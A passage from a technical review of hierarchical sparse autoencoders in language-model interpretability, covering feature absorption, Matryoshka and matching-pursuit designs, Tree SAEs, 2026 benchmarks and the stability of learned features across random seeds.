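Absorption also hides links between latents. To find parents and children, researchers often measure activation coverage, the share of a child's firings in which the parent fires too. This is WeedsPrec applied to latents instead of words. With separate features, the animal latent covers 100 percent of the bird latent's firings, but with absorption it covers none. The relation still leaves a trace, because a is still part of the bird latent's direction. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the resulting mismatch between encoder and decoder might help to recover the hierarchy.

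### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. For Gemma 2 2B, they trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents and required the first 2,048 to reconstruct the input without the rest, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors.

If the smallest dictionary in the bird example contains only the animal latent, the squared error for a bird is 2 when this latent ignores the bird and 1 when it fires, because firing removes *a*. Birds make up 5 percent of the inputs, so absorption would raise this dictionary's average error by 0.05. The reduction of 0.03 in the activations affects the training loss much less, because training multiplies it by the penalty's weight, which was only 0.00003 in Chanin and colleagues' artificial example.

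The results on first letters agree with this reasoning. With 40 active latents per token on average, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder, which shares a fixed number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The Matryoshka version needed one latent per letter on average, while the other needed three. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and it took about 50 percent longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reviews similar benchmark results but points out that nesting doesn't solve these problems completely.

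However, the early latents are the ones that reduce the error most, so they must be frequent or strong, but not necessarily general in WordNet's sense. A common word like "dog" could have an earlier latent than "mammal". The method sorts latents into a few nested groups without assigning children to parents, so researchers still need a measure like activation coverage to turn the groups into a tree.

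### Subtracting one feature at a time

The matching-pursuit autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) selects its activations one at a time, whereas an ordinary autoencoder computes them all at once. It finds the dictionary direction with the largest inner product with the input, subtracts the input's component along that direction, and repeats the search on the remainder.

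Suppose the dictionary contains a direction for animal (1, 0, 0), one for what distinguishes birds (0, 1, 0) and one for what distinguishes fish (0, −0.5, 0.87). An owl with the vector (2, 1, 0) has its largest inner product, 2, with the animal direction. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 1, 0), which the bird direction reconstructs exactly. The bird and fish directions have a cosine of −0.5, but this introduces no error because the owl's reconstruction doesn't use the fish direction.

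Costa and colleagues designed the method for features that are perpendicular across the levels of a hierarchy but not necessarily within a level, a structure they adapted from Park and colleagues. The procedure only guarantees that the remainder after each step is perpendicular to the direction just selected. The remainder need not be perpendicular to earlier directions, although it usually came close in their experiments.

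Costa and colleagues tested matching pursuit on 20 artificial concepts, in which three of the 11 parents had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders aligned children with their parents. The Matryoshka version kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative similarities that weren't in the data. Only matching pursuit recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations, as long as the siblings weren't too similar. Most of the tests on real models used images, where matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors better than other autoencoders with the same number of active latents. Costa and colleagues don't claim that it's better in general.

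The procedure doesn't prevent absorption, either. If the dictionary also contains the combined direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), the owl has an inner product of 2.12 with it, more than with animal. The algorithm then selects the combination first, which leaves a smaller error than animal would (0.5 instead of 1). When the algorithm has few steps, training therefore favors keeping such combinations in the dictionary.

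### Explicit parents and children

A more direct solution is to build the tree into the autoencoder. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives every latent its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that latent fires. Each small autoencoder works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and can activate only one of its 16 or 64 sublatents. Park is a coauthor, and the design follows the functional account, in which a specific concept is the sum of its parent and a contrast within a small subspace.

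They trained it on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard autoencoder, had less absorption on first letters, and used more similar features for translations of the same sentence. The features for English and French differed by an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

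The example trees are easy to understand, but many aren't taxonomies, in which each child is a kind of its parent. A latent for marriage has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and one for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford. Divorce and engagement are thematically related to marriage, as a leash is to a dog, and Stanford is part of the Bay Area, as Osaka is part of Japan. The architecture requires only that a child never fires without its parent, and many relations besides "is a" satisfy that.

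*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this condition can be misleading. In one of the paper's autoencoders, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" appeared to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it also fired, though only weakly, on the political words. Another latent had no recognizable meaning but fired on 20 percent of all tokens, so it appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents.

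They therefore trained a probe to recognize the tokens on which the child fires, and used its direction as an estimate of the true direction of the child's concept. As a second condition, they required the directions of both parent and child to have a large inner product with the probe's direction. For the politics latent, the supposed parent failed this test.

Their Tree SAE arranges latents in two or four layers and gives each one a parent in an earlier layer or an imaginary root. A child can fire only when its parent fires, and the method regularly moves children that have stopped firing to other parents. As in the Matryoshka design, each layer and those before it must reconstruct the input without the later layers. In GPT-2 small, the Tree SAE produced many more pairs that met both conditions than other autoencoders did. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 percent of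 the time. But many latents never fired, and some pairs failed the second condition.

The comparison favours the Tree SAE somewhat, because Cao and colleagues scored it on the two conditions they designed it to meet. Neither they nor Muchane and colleagues report scoring the links against WordNet in their main experiments. A researcher could do this by matching each latent to the synset whose words it detects best, then counting how many linked pairs of latents match hypernym pairs. Shuffling the parents among the children would provide a baseline.

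### Evaluations in 2026

Researchers can check whether an autoencoder finds the true features by testing it on artificial data, whose features they created themselves. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated 768-dimensional vectors from 16,384 features, 10,880 of which belong to 128 trees. A child fires only if its parent does, and siblings never fire together. The features outnumber the dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and each overlaps slightly with many others.

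*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a smaller artificial dataset. Three of the four designs tested, including Matryoshka, explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. In the other version, every design found only the most frequent features. The next table compares the two hierarchical methods that appear in most of these tests.

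| Test | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, 20 artificial concepts | Kept the levels apart but distorted siblings | Recovered both levels and siblings |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 16,384 artificial features | Best match to the true features, poor reconstruction | Better reconstruction without learning the true features |
| *Sanity Checks*, artificial features | Almost no true features | Not tested |
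| Cao and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Less splitting and absorption than TopK | More of both than TopK, but the best reconstruction |

Matching pursuit did well with 20 concepts but poorly on the larger benchmark and in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute its low reconstruction error to small overlaps between features, which a flexible encoder can use without finding the features. Matching pursuit's poor results therefore don't refute the idea that features are perpendicular across levels. The evidence for Matryoshka is better but inconsistent, because its success on artificial data depends heavily on how the researchers generated the data.

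The scores also need testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes autoencoders with random weights, one with a shuffled dictionary, and a perfect one made from the true features. A useful score should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones last, and scores for recovered trees should pass the same test.

### The model, the method or the text

Some of the structure in these trees must come from the method. Muchane and colleagues' autoencoder would have two levels even if the model had no hierarchy, just as clustering turns random vectors into a tree. Readable examples aren't sufficient evidence of a hierarchy in the model, either. Muchane and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues on sparse autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights. These transformers have learned nothing, so any meaningful categories in the latents must come from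 the input text. A hierarchical autoencoder should therefore recover more of WordNet from a trained model than from a random one.

The text also affects the result in a second way when we use an autoencoder instead of clustering unembeddings. The autoencoder learns from passages that researchers choose, which may differ from the model's own training data. If every animal in those passages were a bird, a and b would always occur together, and no autoencoder could separate them.

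Bisecting the same nouns with M* and with Gemma's unembeddings would help separate the influence of the text from that of the model. For example, if both trees put "hen" with "cow" instead of "hawk", the mistake probably comes from the text.

Trees from autoencoders also depend on the autoencoders' random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. With 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across runs. A link between parent and child can recur only if both latents do, so if latents recurred independently, at most about 9 percent of the links could recur. TopK autoencoders, which many of these hierarchical designs build on, depended more on the starting weights than autoencoders with the older penalty on activations.

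The true agreement could be better near the top of the tree. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Most of the unstable ones fire rarely, on particular spellings or other surface forms. General latents fire more often than their children, so they are probably more stable.

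Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents can belong to a subspace that recurs across seeds. For example, mammal, bird and fish might occupy the same plane in every autoencoder, but the directions that divide the plane might differ by seed. Matching latents one by one would then make the trees look more different than they are, as it would with tied eigenvectors. A fair comparison should measure the overlap between the subspaces of matching parents, as g(k) does for the splits of a tree.
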